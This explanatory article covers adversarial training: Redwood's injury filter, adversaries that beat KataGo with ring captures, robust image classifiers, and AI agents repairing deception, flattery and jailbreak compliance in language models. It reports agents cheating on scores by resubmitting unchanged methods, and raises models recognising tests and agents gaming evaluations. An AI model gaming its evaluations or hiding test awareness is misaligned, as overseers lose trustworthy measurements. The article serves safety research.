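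With a deep network, the search for adversarial examples may miss the worst input, and the network may learn something narrower from the examples than its developers intended. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, notes that adding adversarial examples to the training data gives no guarantee against new kinds of attack. Developers therefore have to test whether a repair covers a whole kind of error or only the examples found.

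### A filter for injuries in stories

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tested whether repairing the failures found makes a model reliable. They worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. One language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation that introduced a physical injury. No formula defines an injury, so contractors labelled the examples and did most of the searching for failures.

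The first classifier was trained on about 166,000 labelled passages, most of them harmless. The researchers then attacked it in three rounds. Contractors wrote passages by hand, the language model GPT-3 reworded the successful ones, and contractors rewrote passages with a tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements for any word, starting with those that lowered the score most.

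The table shows the average time contractors needed to find an injury that the classifier missed, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 13 minutes (12 to 14) |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes (31 to 67) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

The final classifier also caught most of the passages that had fooled earlier versions. Passages that fooled it had usually fooled those versions too, so the repairs had apparently not created many new faults. The remaining failures seemed milder. In the worst of ten passages that fooled the first classifier, a character had lost a hand, while the worst of ten that fooled the final one only implied that someone's father had died.

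Doubling the search time is real progress, but an attacker with half an hour could still expect to succeed. Redwood had wanted a classifier that, as far as anyone could tell, never failed. The researchers later said they had fallen well short of this and that their original announcement had been too positive. In a follow-up, one of them needed only about 40 minutes with the tool to get a passage with an obvious, violent injury past the classifier.

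The researchers offered several explanations. Contractors had mostly found borderline cases, so the training data contained few of the blatant failures that mattered most. The classifier was updated only once while contractors were using the tool, so they could repeat tactics that worked. It was also small and had learned little from the attacks. The filter blocked any passage with an estimated chance of injury above about 0.2%. With a cut-off of 50%, it would have let through more than 99% of a separate set of passages written with the tool, most of which contained injuries. The researchers suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style.

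The researchers thought a better-run project might have done better, so they did not conclude that adversarial training can't work. They also thought they had picked an unhelpful task. The classifier often failed because it did not understand that a passage described an injury, whereas the disasters they feared most, such as a model hacking into its own data centre, require great skill. A model that skilled should find it easy to avoid such actions if training gives it the right incentives.

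### A Go program that kept falling for the same trick

Go allows a cleaner test because every game has a definite winner, so nobody has to label the failures. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, had learned by playing against itself and was far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

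The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network when the network played without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule against such passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

A new adversary trained against the repaired program found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. Go programs look ahead by examining possible future positions, and each examination is called a visit. At 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, the new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million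 visits per move, which can take more than an hour, it still won 72% of 50 games.

Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited this weakness. The adversary's strategy loses even to amateurs, so a good player would have little reason to try it. The strategy was also missing from KataGo's training, because KataGo only played against copies of itself. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

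From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary's win rate fell steadily, and it lost all 50 games against one later network. But after more training against the repaired networks, the adversary won 47% of 400 games, again by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more ambitious defences. The first was KataGo's own continued and expanded training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of alternately training the program against the latest adversary and the adversary against the improved program. The third replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defence.

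| Defence | New adversary's method | Visits per move by the defended program | New adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

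Only the "gift" method was really new. The program needlessly let the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then kept the program from recapturing. The other adversaries used rings that differed in size or in the arrangement of stones inside. These differences hardly matter to a person, and an expert can easily teach a novice to defend against all of these rings. The programs had apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general idea.

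Wang and colleagues compared how KataGo's network responded to a position that contained a ring and to one that differed by a single stone and had no ring. A few parts of one layer responded very differently to the two positions, and adversarial training had changed the activity of the same parts in a similar way. This showed roughly where the weakness lay, but not how to repair it for every ring.

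The defences did make attacks require more computation, so Wang and colleagues thought that much more adversarial training might eventually make an attack impractical. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, and suggested that training against enough different attacks might be sufficient. The obstacle is finding those attacks, since training the adversaries in their nine-round loop took 18 times as much computation as training the defences.

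Later reports support the same conclusion but are less thorough. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies settings with several independent agents, reports that the robustness gained from such defences collapsed when attackers retrained and their share of the agents changed. In August 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported remarks by Ke Jie, a Go champion who had lost to the program AlphaGo, in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*. Ke said that people can now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. This was a comment in a livestream, not a controlled test.

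### What robust training costs

Adversarial training has worked best for image classifiers, where the attacker is assumed to make only small pixel changes and a search for failures can follow the gradient. The improvement carries over to new photographs, but mostly for the kind of change the developers trained against. Taori and colleagues found in their comparison that it did little to protect against most natural changes.

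The results have improved slowly. The table shows four robust classifiers from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), tested on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with each pixel value changed by at most 4/255.

| Year and design | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under a single attack method | Accuracy under a standard set of attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020, wide ResNet | 70.5% | 43.7% | 40.0% |
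| 2022, XCiT-L | 75.8% | 52.1% | 49.6% |
| 2023, ConvNeXt-S | 75.0% | 56.1% | 53.6% |
| 2024, Swin-B | 79.1% | 55.6% | 53.1% |

With 1,000 photographs, each figure is uncertain by about three percentage points. The set of attacks lowered accuracy by two to four points more than the single method did, so a developer who ran only the single method would overstate how well the repair worked.

A larger comparison, *VanillaBench* (2026), found that robust ImageNet classifiers scored between 26% and 64% under attack at the same limit, and between 50% and 84% on ordinary photographs. The robust models were substantially less accurate on ordinary photographs than normally trained models of the same or a similar design, so the robust training itself lowers ordinary accuracy. Older or smaller designs could also have contributed to the loss.

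For a language model, the corresponding drawback is often a needless refusal. Redwood's filter rejected 25.5% of harmless passages before adversarial training and 24.5% after, so the strict cut-off caused these rejections, not the training. They did little harm in this task, because the story generator wrote another continuation whenever the filter rejected one, and human raters liked the filtered stories almost as much as the unfiltered ones. A chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless questions would be far more annoying, because its users can't swap their question for another.

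### Repairing language models automatically

Much of the work of repairing a language model is trying one training method after another, and AI agents can now do this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to repair in small open models. The faults included deception, flattery, revealing private information and obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards).

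Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training the model and received scores on three to five public tests. They could see one another's results but not the test questions, and the rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model. For each test, the score was the share of the remaining gap that the method closed:

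$$\text{share closed}=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{original score}}{1-\text{original score}}$$

An improvement from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap they closed on each test. With two tests, closing 90% of one gap and 10% of the other gives 30%, and closing 90% of one and none of the other gives zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by repairing only the easiest version of a fault.

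For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced the bad behaviour in almost all of the open-ended audits, in which another model held conversations designed to provoke it. But the improvement did not generalise when the agents optimised for only one test, which is the study's most direct evidence about what a repair covers. The jailbreak tests, by contrast, disguised harmful requests in three ways, so a method that blocked only one disguise would have scored badly.

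These repairs were partial. In two runs on flattery with the full set-up, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap. After an average of 6.4 hours, their methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults the researchers had made proposals for. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and probably included some luck.

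In a further experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, to avoid all ten faults. After about 60 hours, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on the audits, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full safety training. In this experiment, the researchers discarded any method that increased needless refusals or made the model more likely to recognise when it was being tested. The main experiments on small models checked only for losses in knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, so a method that made a model refuse more harmless requests might have passed.

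Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the researchers warn that an agent more intent on high scores might manipulate the tests.

The larger limitation is that an agent can repair a fault only if somebody already knows about it and can measure it. A new or very rare fault has no test, so the agents have nothing to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the related concern that, when safety work is hard to judge, agents that are not trying to deceive anyone could still produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a model that was still unsafe.

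### When the easy failures are gone

Repairing a model makes the next test less informative if testers repeat the same search. Suppose a model has ten easy faults, each of which a search has a 90% chance of finding, and two hard faults, each with a 5% chance. The first search finds about nine faults and looks excellent. After a few rounds of repair, only the two hard faults remain, and the same search has a 90% chance of finding neither.

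Random testing gets less informative too. Ziegler and colleagues ran their four classifiers on 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 contained injuries. Three classifiers missed two injuries each and the fourth missed three, so the test could not establish whether adversarial training had made failures in normal use any rarer. Testers using a separate sample for each classifier would need about 2.3 million labelled passages per classifier to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from two misses in 100,000 passages to one.

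Testers can instead measure how hard it is to find a new failure, as Redwood did by timing its contractors. This is still useful when random failures are too rare to count, but the result depends on who is searching. The failures that contractors found in the final classifier mostly involved ambiguous injuries, while researchers using different tactics with the same tool found failures involving blatant ones.

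It also helps to keep some tests out of the repair process, as Chen and colleagues did. They used the unseen test to choose which methods to examine further, so a good score on it could partly reflect that choice. Their final check was the open-ended audits, which had played no part in the choice. Once developers use a test to select or train models, they need a new one.

In the nine-round Go experiment, the final program was largely resistant to the adversaries from earlier rounds, but a separately trained adversary beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits per move. That adversary was trained with less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the program. Testing against the earlier adversaries alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that the repair had worked. More look-ahead did not solve the problem either. The last adversary trained in the nine rounds won 42% of games at 65,536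 visits, although the separately trained one won only 4% at 4,096 visits and had stopped improving.

Three of the intermediate programs had also seemed unusually robust, because the adversaries trained against them did rather badly. But the last adversary beat all three, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that these programs were no more robust than the final one and that the searches against them had got stuck.
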